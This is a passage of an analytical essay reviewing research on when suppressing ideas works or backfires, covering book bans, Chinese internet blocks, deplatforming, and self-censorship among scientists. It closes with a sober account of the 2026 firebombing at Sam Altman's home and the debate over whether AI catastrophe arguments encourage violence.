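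*Book bans in political context* (Goncalves, Langrock and colleagues, 2024) reports a seemingly conflicting result. Across 2,532 school bans from the same year, it found that interest in the books stayed about the same, both nationally and by state. Slides from an earlier stage of the project, *Quantifying the origins and impacts of book bans in U.S. public schools* (Spoon, Langrock and colleagues, 2023), show large gaps in the data. The team had sales figures for 13% of the bans, library checkouts (all from Seattle) for 48%, and Google searches for 62%. Many of the missing books were too unpopular to appear in the data. An increase from two readers to four would not show up either, though a change that small would hardly matter to either side.

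The two teams also reached different results for little-known writers. Among the 25 most-banned titles, less experienced authors gained about 25% and established authors gained nothing. The banned books that Goncalves and colleagues studied were mostly obscure and gained almost nothing. Both results make sense if a ban helps an unknown author only when people hear about it. A famous novelist's readers already know the book exists, so they learn little from news of a ban, while a picture book removed in a batch of forty gets no news coverage. "I don't think many people even know about these books being banned," Katie Spoon said in CU Boulder's *Women of color disproportionately targeted by book bans, study finds*.

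Bans can benefit the people who promote them even if readership goes up. Goncalves and colleagues found that right-leaning counties where conservatives had been losing ground were more likely to ban books than neighbouring counties, and interpret the bans as symbolic politics meant to rally voters. The library study found that Republican fundraising emails mentioned book bans more often once the bans began. Its evidence that mentioning the bans brought in money is only a correlation, found only in conservative states.

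Brookings' *Politics and school libraries* describes a search of high school catalogues in October 2022 for 65 newly published LGBTQ+ titles for young adults. After controlling for how many similar older titles each school already had, schools in districts that had faced a book challenge the year before were 0.55 percentage points less likely to hold one, a fall of 55% from an average of about 1%. This is weak evidence for such a large percentage, because only 82 schools were in challenged districts. If the figure is the chance of holding any given title, as the low average suggests, the shortfall comes to about 29 books across all of them. But the search does cover purchases in the first months after publication, and a librarian's quiet decision not to order a book creates no publicity.

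### Two websites blocked in China

On 29 September 2014 the Chinese government blocked Instagram, apparently to keep photographs of police using tear gas on protesters in Hong Kong from reaching the mainland. Users there then needed a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a computer abroad. In a large sample of posts tagged with mainland locations, the number of people posting each day fell from about 6,400 to 3,400, so about 53% kept posting. Some already had a VPN, but many must have just started using one, since one VPN app rose overnight from the 1,229th most downloaded on Chinese iPhones to the sixth. Estimates of how many people evaded the block range from 8 to 16 million, depending on the share of users assumed to tag their posts with a location.

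The block did reduce Instagram use, as the app lost nearly half its mainland users. But people who got around the block with a VPN could also reach every other forbidden site. On the day of the block, people in mainland China created Twitter accounts at about six times the usual rate, although the government had blocked Twitter since 2009. Twitter use in Hong Kong did not jump, which suggests that the new users joined because of the block rather than the protests. At first they mostly followed entertainers and athletes. Over the next two days, views of censored Chinese-language Wikipedia pages about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and the country's leaders also rose, though those counts include readers outside China.

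Nobody has directly counted how many of these people went on to read about politics. The best evidence comes from July 2017, when the dissident Liu Xiaobo died. Among Twitter users who had joined in the week after the block, about three times as many discussed his death as normal sign-up rates would predict. Sign-ups had risen about sixfold, so a typical newcomer was perhaps half as likely to discuss it as an ordinary new user. The block still added politically engaged users, because it brought in so many people. In the months after the block, the authorities made VPNs harder to use.

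In May 2015 the Chinese government blocked all of Chinese-language Wikipedia. Page views fell by more than a third within two hours, a loss of about 3 million a day, and VPN downloads did not rise. This block was as sudden as the Instagram block, so suddenness can't explain why only the Instagram block drove people to evade censorship. A more likely reason is that people had friends on Instagram whom no Chinese site could replace, while anyone who wanted an encyclopaedia could use a domestic one.

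Much of what Wikipedia's mainland readers lost was material they had not been looking for, so they had no reason to download a VPN to read it. About half the lost views were of pages within a few clicks of that day's front page, and those pages were more likely to concern history and politics than the ones people sought out themselves.

### Giving students a way round the firewall

Instead of studying people who had lost access to something, Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave access to people who had never had it. They recruited 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing and set aside 331 who already evaded censorship. They then randomly assigned the rest to four groups:

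- 313 received a good VPN, worth $25 a month, free for 18 months.
- 650 received the VPN and four months of encouragement to read foreign news.
- 328 received the encouragement but no VPN.
- 185 received neither.

Only 55% of the students who got the VPN alone ever activated it. By comparison, 86% of students who won a free account with a Chinese video service activated it within a week, so the low VPN figure was not due to students ignoring the researchers' messages. Among students who got only the VPN and used it regularly, fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news. These users spent their time on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, where encryption hid what they read.

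The encouragement began with two months of newsletters about foreign news sites, which had little effect. For the next two months, students took quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which they could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Among those who had activated the VPN, time spent reading the paper rose to 5.6 minutes a week. After the payments stopped, students who had received both the VPN and the encouragement still read it for 3.4 minutes a week more than those who had received only the VPN. This comparison counts students who never activated the VPN as reading for zero minutes. Paying subscribers in the United States averaged only about 13 minutes a week.

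Chen and Yang conclude that students had underestimated the value of foreign news to them, and that neither fear nor lack of interest in politics had kept them from reading it. The payments were too small to overcome much fear. About 62% of the women and 77% of the men also used the VPN at least once to look at pornography, even though they knew the server logged their activity, so surveillance evidently didn't inhibit them much.

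At the end of the experiment, about 23% of the encouraged students paid to keep the VPN. This is one of the study's best-known results, but it is fairly weak evidence that they had come to value uncensored news, because nearly 21% of the students who got only the VPN also wanted to renew, and they had read almost no foreign news. Most of the demand at renewal was probably for Google and entertainment. The reading times are better evidence that the effect of encouragement lasted.

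The news that students read also changed their opinions. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a brief from a Stanford research centre, reports that their trust in the Chinese government fell by 21%, and that they became more pessimistic about the economy and more likely to plan on studying abroad. A government that considers only its own interests therefore has some reason to censor if it fears losing public trust. But the students became no more likely to take part in protests, which Chinese censors are thought to fear most. The news also didn't spread far. When a student who read foreign news knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly.

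The participants were mostly students at one of China's top universities, so other people might have responded more or less strongly. About a quarter dropped out before the final survey, though at similar rates in each group.

The experiment also shows that the prevention rate depends on what spread "without suppression" means. If it means that the government unblocks foreign news tomorrow, the rate is close to zero, because these students would read about as little of it as before. The rate could be very high if the comparison is instead with how much they would read had they grown up with a free press and learned what it was good for. The absence of a surge of interest after a long-standing ban ends therefore doesn't show that the ban had no effect.

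### Why small inconveniences work

People in China can get around the government's firewall with a VPN. When the experiment began, VPNs were free or cost up to $25 a month, no law explicitly regulated their use, and the authorities did not usually punish people for reading foreign sites. Yet only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly paid for one. The South China Morning Post's *Censorship in China* cites an estimate by the political scientist Margaret Roberts that Twitter's share of the Chinese market is 1 to 2% of what it would be if the government unblocked it.

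Roberts's *Censored* (2018) argues that the gaps in this kind of censorship are deliberate. She compares it to a tax on information rather than a ban, because people can still get the information if they accept the extra expense, time and inconvenience. She calls this friction, and distinguishes it from fear, which deters people with punishment, and flooding, which buries unwelcome information under other material. Small obstacles are enough to deter most people, who are busy and have little interest in politics. Those who get past the obstacles tend to be richer, better educated and more political, and a government can watch or threaten this small group more easily than a whole population.

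Friction is also hard to notice. Roberts explained to Farrell, in *China is weaponizing online distraction*, that friction and flooding steer people elsewhere without making the censorship obvious. A user whose page loads slowly may blame the connection. China slowed Google down for years before blocking it completely in 2014, which gave people time to get used to domestic search engines. But when the government arrests someone or suddenly blocks a site, everyone can tell that it thinks something is worth hiding. In April 2016 some students in the Beijing experiment realised that the government had blocked *The Economist* over its coverage of China's leaders, and they began to spend significantly more time on it.

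Roberts calls crises the "Achilles heel" of friction-based censorship in an APARC interview, *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*. In a crisis, people want information badly enough to make the extra effort to get it, and once they have a VPN, other censored information is easier to reach too.

Friction may succeed in China partly because the government also closely controls domestic media and the domestic sites that replace foreign ones. It also punishes some people for what they write, as it punished Li Wenliang. A government that only slowed down foreign websites, and let domestic newspapers print what they liked, would probably suppress much less.

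### Closed accounts and forums

American social media companies can remove a user or a whole forum from their own sites, but not from the rest of the internet. In 2015 Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion forums, closed one devoted to mocking fat people and another to racism against black people. In *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues tracked the members of both forums. More of them than expected stopped using Reddit. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful. The researchers identified hate speech by words typical of the closed forums, so members who switched to new slang would have appeared to use less of it. They also could not see what people who left Reddit wrote elsewhere.

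In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied two forums that set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them, one for supporters of Donald Trump and one for "incels", men who resent their lack of sexual partners. After the move, both communities had fewer posts, active users and newcomers. But the Trump supporters who moved showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation. The loss of newcomers is a success for anyone trying to stop an idea from gaining a mass following, but the move may have increased the risk of violence from a few committed believers.

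In *Disrupting Hate* (2023), Daniel Thomas and Laila Wahedi, who worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, examined six occasions when Facebook removed a hate organisation's known members all at once. Using difference-in-differences, they found that the remaining audience then viewed and posted less hateful content on average. The people closest to the organisations reacted angrily for a short time, but then became less engaged too. The study covers only behaviour on Facebook, and outsiders can't easily repeat it because Meta owns the data.

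After a mob attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation. Stefan McCabe and colleagues, in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (2024), tracked more than 500,000 American users. Misinformation fell among both the owners of the removed accounts and the people who had followed them, and many other people who had been spreading it chose to leave Twitter. The researchers could not separate the effect of the removals from that of the attack, which might have changed what people posted anyway.

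Parler, an alternative to Twitter popular with the far right, was offline from 11 January to 25 February 2021 after Amazon stopped hosting it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (2023), used panels that recorded people's browsing across many sites. Parler's users became 11 percentage points more likely to visit similar networks, which were still online, on a given day from a computer, and 16 points more likely from a phone. Their total activity on such networks did not fall.

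Removing a famous person's account might draw more attention to them elsewhere, which studies of a single site would miss. Another study by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2025), therefore measured Google searches and Wikipedia page views, covering 165 removals of 101 influencers. A year after removal, attention was an estimated 63% lower on Google and 43% lower on Wikipedia than it would otherwise have been. These influencers depended on a large audience seeing them daily, and most of that audience apparently didn't follow them to other sites. But searches for a person are an imperfect measure of belief in what that person says, and other people may have kept spreading the same ideas.

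### What makes suppression work or backfire

Converted to prevention rates, the results vary enormously:

| Restriction | What researchers measured | Approximate prevention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Local bans on the 25 most-banned US library books | Borrowing in 38 states | −12% |
| Local bans on 443 other library books | Borrowing in 38 states | About 0 |
| Taking Parler offline | Its users' activity on all fringe networks | About 0 |
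| China's block on Instagram | People posting from the mainland | 47% |
| Removing influencers from social media | Google searches for them a year later | 63% |
| China's block on Twitter | Share of the Chinese market | 98–99% |

The Twitter figure is the least certain, since nobody can observe how popular the site would be in an uncensored China. The measures also differ too much for the exact ranking to mean a great deal. But a simple model accounts for most of the pattern. Let *v* be what someone expects to gain from reading a thing, *a* the extra interest that a restriction creates, and *c* the extra trouble it causes. Without the restriction, people read if *v* is above zero. With it, they read if

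*v* + *a* > *c*

Suppression backfires when *a* is larger than *c* for many people who would not otherwise have read the material, and it works when *c* is larger than *v* + *a* for most people who would have read it.

Visibility raises *a*. A ban elsewhere can only increase reading among borrowers in a state with no bans, because it creates interest in a book without making it harder for them to borrow. Well-publicised local bans are therefore the clearest failures in the table. Similarly, deleting a post from the forum LessWrong in 2010 helped make the post famous. But visibility is not enough on its own. Everyone who tried to open Wikipedia could see that it was blocked, and most of them went without it.

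The more people already want restricted material, the more trouble they will take to reach it. Instagram's heaviest users were the most likely to get a VPN, while the Beijing students had so little interest in foreign news that making it easier to reach changed nothing. But demand can change, and quizzes costing a few dollars raised the students' interest for more than a year. Low demand also helps an idea's opponents only until a crisis makes people curious about it.

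A substitute can help censors by drawing people away from banned material, but it can also weaken a ban by supplying the same kind of material elsewhere. A domestic encyclopaedia made it easy for people to give up Wikipedia, which suited the censors. When Parler was closed, its users could easily find the same kind of material on Gab and Rumble.

Control of channels raises *c* and probably matters most. The Chinese government can slow down or block every foreign site at once, while Facebook controls one very large site and a school board controls a few shelves. The censors behind the 1569 Antwerp index and the 2021 bans in American schools did not control every channel, so readers or printers could go elsewhere.

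These studies may make suppression look more effective than an average attempt would be, because experienced censors avoid moves they expect to backfire. China's slow treatment of Google is an example. Like the famous historical cases, the studies may also miss some successful suppression, because the quietest restrictions don't appear in any public list, court case or news report.

An AI company that sued to stop the sale of a book about AI catastrophe would face the worst conditions for suppression, because the lawsuit would be news and the book's argument is available from hundreds of other sources. The same company could quite easily discourage its own staff from voicing their fears, or their doubts about those fears, because it controls their jobs and the internal channels they use. Outsiders would not know what they were missing, and there may be no other source for what an employee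 has seen.

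## Surveys and experiments on how well people foresee an idea's harm

Anyone who objects to an idea for its consequences is predicting how other people will react to it. The editors of *Nature Human Behaviour* expected some findings to stigmatise whole groups, just as officials in 1918 expected honest news about influenza to cause panic. Psychologists have tested such predictions by asking some people how the public would react to a finding and others how they would react themselves.

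### Expected and reported reactions

Cory Clark, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and three colleagues described two such experiments, with 1,865 American adults, in *Harm Hypervigilance in Public Reactions to Scientific Evidence* (2023). In the first, 983 people read passages from five real studies with findings that might upset someone. One found that women benefit more from male mentors than from female ones, and another that children with same-sex parents are no worse off than other children. They also read about an invented study of political intolerance. A third of the participants said which of ten responses to each finding they would support, such as paying for more research or discouraging young women scientists from approaching female mentors. The rest estimated what percentage of American adults would support each response.

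The forecasters expected too much support for harmful responses and too little for helpful ones, according to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Public May Overestimate Pushback Against Controversial Research Findings*. The average overestimate of harm was "medium to large", which in psychology usually means roughly 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations. If those are standard deviations of the forecasts, and the forecasts followed a bell curve, 69% to 79% of forecasters guessed too high.

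In the second experiment, with 882 people, Clark's team promised $100 to each cause that most participants supported and $100 gift cards to the five most accurate forecasters. The results were much the same, so careless guessing is an unlikely explanation. Some participants may still have hidden their harsher views, because one person's answer would rarely change which causes won a majority. They could look generous with almost no effect on the donations.

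Another possible explanation is that people who are unsure of a percentage guess towards the middle:

guess = *w* × true share + (1 − *w*) × 50%

With *w* at 0.7, a person would guess 22% support for a response that 10% of people support, and 71% for one that 80% support. Someone who made only this error would overestimate rare harmful reactions and underestimate common helpful ones without being especially pessimistic about the public. Participants did correctly expect the helpful responses to be more popular. Their forecasts of harm were too high whichever explanation is right, but guessing towards the middle would also make people underestimate a harmful reaction that was common. The result may therefore not apply to a society like the one Kitcher imagined, where many people are ready to believe the damaging idea.

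The more participants overestimated harm, the more willing they were to censor research. In terms of the earlier decision rule, they may have set the chance of harm too high, but people who already want to censor a finding may also look for harms to justify censoring it.

Campaigners can be too optimistic about how people will react. *Impact of NGOs' undercover videos on citizens' emotions and pro-social behaviors* found that animal activists overestimated how much the public would donate and how much an undercover video would increase people's engagement. They also expected viewers' distress to last longer than it did. Someone who amplifies a warning for its effects also relies on a forecast, and may overestimate the good it will do.

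None of these experiments could detect a rare violent reaction. In Clark's first experiment, about 330 people reported their own reactions. Even if a survey that size found nobody who would turn violent, the true share could still be as high as 3 ÷ 330, or about 0.9%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is more than two million American adults. The experiment also measured people's support for policies after they read a short passage, not what they might do after months of broadcasts like RTLM's.

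An average may also hide people who move in the opposite direction. Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2025), in *When the Shot Backfires*, gave 1,576 people summaries of research on violent video games. People who played these games little or not at all moved towards whatever conclusion they had read. But when the heaviest players read that the games increase aggression, they came to believe that the games reduce it.

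### Harm to others and offence to oneself

W. Phillips Davison coined the term "third-person effect" in 1983, as *The Third-Person Effect 40 Years After Davison Penned It* (2023) recounts, when he proposed that people overestimate how much the media influence the attitudes and behaviour of others. Many surveys have since found that people think harmful media affect others more than themselves. In a representative group, the average effect on oneself has to equal the average effect on other people, so when most of the group reports a gap, many of them must be wrong. But the gap doesn't show which estimate is wrong, because people may judge others correctly and underestimate the influence on themselves.

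People who expect others to be influenced by a message are more likely to support censoring it. *Is the Third-Person Effect Real?* (2016) reanalysed 13 studies with 6,414 participants and found that support for censorship depended more on how much people expected others to be influenced than on the difference between that and the influence they expected on themselves. Fear for other people therefore seems to matter more than believing oneself harder to fool.

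How offended people are themselves may matter more than either. Zhang (2023), in *Perceived offensiveness to the self, not that to others*, asked 727 American adults how much pornography, beer commercials and graphic violence offended them and other people. It also asked how likely each kind of material was to change their own behaviour and other people's for the worse. The table shows how much support for censorship rose, on a seven-point scale, with each extra point on one of these measures, holding the other measures and the respondent's age, sex and race constant. Results marked "n.s." are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

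| Measure | Pornography | Beer commercials | Graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence to oneself | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Offence to others | −0.04 (n.s.) | 0.07 (n.s.) | 0.02 (n.s.) |
| Harm to oneself | 0.09 (n.s.) | 0.03 (n.s.) | 0.03 (n.s.) |
| Harm to others | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

By these figures, a three-point difference in how much pornography offends two people goes with a two-point difference in their support for censoring it. A three-point difference in how much harm they expect it to do to others goes with a difference in support of only a third of a point. This suggests that some people who talk about public harm mainly want to get rid of something they dislike. But a person may find pornography offensive because she thinks it damages people, and in that case holding offence constant would hide part of the influence of expected harm. In Clark's first experiment, participants'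 harm forecasts did not depend on how offensive the findings seemed, though they found more offensive findings harder to understand.

The pattern also varies with the subject. In *Third-Person Effect and Hate Speech Censorship on Facebook*, Guo and Johnson found that American students who thought hate speech affected them personally were more supportive of censoring it, perhaps because some of them had been its targets.

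Party advantage also affects support for regulation. *Partisan self-interest is an important driver for people’s support for the regulation* studied attitudes to targeted political advertising. Republicans underestimated how much such advertising had helped their party in the 2016 presidential election, and the study estimates that their support for stricter rules would fall significantly if they knew. Most of this research is American, but Chung and Wihbey (2024), in *Social media regulation, third-person effect, and public views*, also surveyed people in Britain, South Korea and Mexico. There too, people's beliefs about how social media influence themselves and others helped predict their support for regulation.

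### Well-meant censorship by scientists

Scholars make similar forecasts about readers. In a 1948 survey of American psychologists, 17% of the men and 25% of the women wanted Alfred Kinsey's research on sexual behaviour censored. One respondent, presumably worried about people outside the profession, said the research was corrupting "the young, the suggestible, the weak".

*Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023) cites that survey in arguing that well-meaning scientists do much of the censoring of science. These scientists want to protect vulnerable groups or colleagues' careers, as well as themselves. The economist Roland Fryer, who found no racial difference in police shootings, said colleagues took him aside and told him not to publish because it would ruin his career.

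The article has weaker evidence about scholars' motives than about their attempts to silence one another. It uses a database from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, which campaigns for free speech and employed some of the article's authors. Scholars targeted other scholars for their research in 64 cases in the database between 2000 and June 2023, nearly all of which involved concerns about harm. But a scholar who merely dislikes a finding can also call it harmful, and public campaigns may differ from quiet rejections that leave no record.

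Clark and her co-authors also cited a New Zealand survey in which 53% of academics said they were not free to state controversial opinions. Two critics pointed out that very few of the invited academics had replied. *Reply to Darlow and Gray* (Clark, al-Gharbi and colleagues, 2024) accepted that the true rate of self-censorship might be higher or lower.

The 2023 article concedes that censorship may sometimes do more good than harm. It proposes forecasting tournaments, in which scientists and editors would predict the harm from controversial research and others would later check the predictions against what happened. These tournaments are needed because the experiments on overestimated harm tested members of the public, and editors may forecast better or worse than they do.

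### Psychology professors and taboo conclusions

Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024), in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, asked professors about ten conclusions that 41 scholars had helped them identify as taboo. These included the conclusions that genes explain at least 10% of the variation in race differences in intelligence test scores and that transgender identity is sometimes a product of social influence. In late 2021 the researchers invited 4,603 professors, and 470 (about 10%) answered at least some questions.

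Professors' average reluctance to share their beliefs in a professional setting ranged from 26 to 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, depending on the conclusion. Tenured professors (average 40) were about as reluctant as untenured ones (41). For nine of the ten conclusions, professors who thought the conclusion was true were more reluctant to share their beliefs than those who doubted it. The exception was the claim that academia discriminates against black people, where the doubters were more reluctant.

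Self-censorship can distort what scholars think their colleagues believe. Suppose 40 of 100 professors accept a conclusion and half of them keep quiet about it, while only a fifth of the other 60 keep quiet. Anyone listening will hear 20 supporters and 48 opponents, so support will seem to be 29% instead of 40%. A young researcher might conclude that the evidence is weaker than it is, even though nobody has been told to keep quiet.

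Few of the professors wanted to suppress research. About 42% said it should never happen, and another 34% would allow it only with evidence that nothing else could prevent the harm. Only 7% would allow it on less than clear evidence of harm. The professors' average support for ostracising scholars who offer genetic or evolutionary explanations for race or sex differences was 15 out of 100, and their average support for firing them was 6. Yet they rated the risks of sharing their own views at an average of 55 for ostracism and 64 for attacks on social media.

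The professors may have overestimated their colleagues' hostility, much as Clark's forecasters overestimated the public's. But the two questions used different scales, and a few hostile colleagues can do a lot of damage. If each of 30 colleagues in a department independently has a 5% chance of being willing to attack someone online, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Firing someone, however, usually takes the agreement of people in authority, and the professors rated the risk of being fired at only 18.

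The low response rate is a serious weakness. Respondents resembled psychology professors as a whole in age, sex, rank and politics, but that doesn't show whether they were unusually worried about censorship. The most fearful professors may not have replied, and those angriest about taboos may have been especially keen to reply.

### Researchers caught in political controversy

Joanna Kempner, a sociologist at Rutgers University, studied researchers who had already attracted political attention. In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, tried to cancel five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), four of them for research on sexual behaviour. The House of Representatives rejected the proposal by two votes. In October a congressional staff member mistakenly sent the NIH a much longer list of grants, which a conservative Christian group later said it had compiled. The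 NIH reviewed and defended every grant, and nobody lost funding.

For *The Chilling Effect* (2008), Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers (a 64% response rate) and surveyed all 162, of whom 82 (51%) replied. Half of the respondents said they had since removed words such as "gay" or "needle-exchange" from the titles and summaries of their grant applications. One researcher told her, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Another 7% had reframed their studies to make them less sensitive, and 17% had dropped studies or not renewed them. Four people had changed jobs because of the controversy, including one who left academic research.

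Even if none of the 80 people who didn't reply changed anything, about 42 of the 162, or 26%, removed words. Three people refused to take part because they feared someone might subpoena the data, while eight were enthusiastic, so the sample could be biased in either direction. Respondents were recalling decisions from two or three years earlier, and Kempner did not claim to have proved that the controversy caused those decisions. Some respondents censored themselves even though they were proud to be on the list.

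Some researchers gave up work on condom use and childhood sexual abuse, but a count of cancelled grants would have shown no suppression. The disguised titles also made the damage harder to measure, because nobody could reliably search the NIH's database for research on sexuality.

More recent surveys suggest that this behaviour has spread beyond the people politicians name. Arizona State University's SciOPS panel asked scientists what had changed since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and 55% said they had edited keywords in research proposals. The Conversation's *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship* reports that the 280 respondents came from 131 universities and that more than a third had abandoned plans to study at least one topic.

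State laws may have had a similar effect. Ruediger, McCracken and Barefield (2026), in *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*, surveyed 4,003 researchers, mostly about other matters. In the 21 states that restrict teaching on subjects such as race and gender, 29% said they had avoided research topics because of state law or policy, compared with 20% of the whole sample. Those states have about 38% of the American population. If they also had about 38% of the respondents, roughly 15% of the researchers elsewhere gave the same answer, so the laws may account for only part of the 29%.

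All these surveys depend on what researchers say about themselves. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, instead looked at what economists wrote, using 14,412 working papers (drafts circulated before journal review) from 2020 to 2025. In February 2025 federal agencies began to scrutinise research for words such as "diversity" and "climate change". The study used difference-in-differences to compare American universities that relied heavily on the National Science Foundation (NSF) for research money with those that relied on it less.

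At the more dependent universities, the chance that a paper's summary used a listed word in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to less dependent ones. At most about 15% of all papers used a listed word in this way, so if the more dependent universities started near that average, their rate fell by about half. The fall extended beyond papers that acknowledged NSF money. The paper attributes it to self-censorship, since the government did not control what working papers said.

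Research in economics often takes years, so work on many of the 2025 papers must have begun before the lists appeared. Some economists probably reworded their papers or held them back rather than choosing new subjects. Self-censorship can also be temporary. In interviews for *Public backlash against science communicators*, some of them with Australians, several people described scientists who withdrew from public debate after hostility and later returned.

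## Claims that AI catastrophe arguments provoke violence, speed up AI or serve companies

Critics say that AI catastrophe arguments provoke violence, speed up the development of AI, and serve the companies that build it. The evidence on these claims consists mostly of events and testimony. Surveys and experiments can't detect a reaction that occurs in one person in a hundred million, and nobody can test whether OpenAI would have been founded if its founders hadn't read the books they did.

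### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set fire to the top of a driveway gate. Nobody was hurt. About 90 minutes later, a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, who was carrying kerosene and incendiary devices. Villalobos (2026), an FBI agent, stated in *Criminal Complaint* that video from both places appears to show him.

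Officers also found a document in three parts. In the first, titled "Your Last Warning", the writer said that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that he "must lead by example" if he was going to urge others to kill. He listed the names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. The second part was "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. According to Villalobos, Moreno-Gama apparently wrote the document and emailed a version to people at his former college on the day of the attack. Abrams (2026) reports in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that Moreno-Gama had earlier told the makers of a podcast that AI would probably end the human race. If the document is his, he clearly had the catastrophe argument in mind.

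Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a category that includes firebombs. They said they would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials (U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026)). He pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May to attempted murder and attempted arson (Newsday, 2026). His public defender said he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. The prosecutor complained that the defence had blacked out most of the doctor's report (Courthouse News).

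At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which offers treatment instead of prosecution, though his lawyer was not seeking it at that stage. She said he had been in acute psychosis at the time of the attack. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026)). Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reports that police had also been looking for a young woman they thought might have helped him, who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout.

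Other people have threatened or attacked targets connected with AI, but their reasons have varied. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees to shelter in place after a man threatened to attack staff at its San Francisco offices, according to Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026). He had been associated with Stop AI, a protest group opposed to building superintelligence. The group said it had expelled him and told the police that he might be dangerous. On 6 April 2026 someone fired 13 bullets into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre. Investigators reportedly found a note there reading "No Data Centers" (Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*). Within days of the firebombing, someone also shot at Altman's house, according to *Rising Anti-AI Sentiment Ignites Violent Attacks Against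 Tech Leaders, Local Officials*.

*The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes two incidents in April involving Anthropic. On the 15th, a man followed an employee into the company's lobby and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. He left without violence, and police made no arrest. Another man, who had applied for a job there under a false name, allegedly threatened to skin employees' children as punishment for a supposed theft. By May, American law enforcement agencies were warning of "anti-tech extremism", according to a Wired report listed in the OECD's *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI* (2026).

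Of these incidents, only the firebombing and probably the November threat were clearly connected to fears of superintelligence. The Indianapolis gunman objected to a building, and the job applicant seems to have had a private grievance.

AI safety groups condemned the attack on Altman at once. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI". PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful systems, said that Moreno-Gama had no role in the group but had joined its online forum about two years earlier. He had posted about 34 messages there. None explicitly called for violence, though the group had flagged one as "ambiguous" (Associated Press' *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home* (2026)). Although he was not one of its organisers, PauseAI cannot fairly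 say that its arguments never reached him, because he took part in its forum.

### What a few attacks can show

Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, argues that apocalyptic talk about AI may be worsening a real trend of political violence. She says fear of the apocalypse makes people more willing to take extreme action. She points to the Islamic State and to white supremacists who hope to hasten society's collapse. She also cites the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it.

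The comparison with the Islamic State omits that its leaders told followers to kill, whereas Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hinton ask for laws and research. Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. If so many people expect the apocalypse and hardly any attack anyone, expecting it must be a weak cause of violence, at least without someone to name an enemy and approve of killing him. The Zizian case is also a poor example, because none of the dead worked on AI.

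Estimating how often the catastrophe argument leads to violence requires the number of attacks it caused and the number of people who believe it, and neither is well known. The poll Franzen cites implies that about 170 million American adults think AI is at least somewhat likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually. If one of them commits such an attack in a year, the usual 95% interval for a single event means the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from one attack every forty years to five or six a year. Counting from 2014, when Bostrom's book came out, would lower the estimate, but far fewer people had heard the argument then.

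Even an exact rate would not show what the warnings caused. The number of extra attacks is

extra attacks = *N* × (*r*₁ − *r*₀)

where *N* is the number of people the argument reaches, *r*₁ is their rate of violence, and *r*₀ is the rate for the same people had they never heard it. A man in acute psychosis might have fixed on a different enemy. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people between 1978 and 1995 because he hated industrial society, and Lubrano (2026), in *War Against Technology*, traces anti-technology extremism back decades. On the other hand, the argument may decide who the victim is even when it doesn't create the violence. Altman has reason to care about that, whatever the national total.

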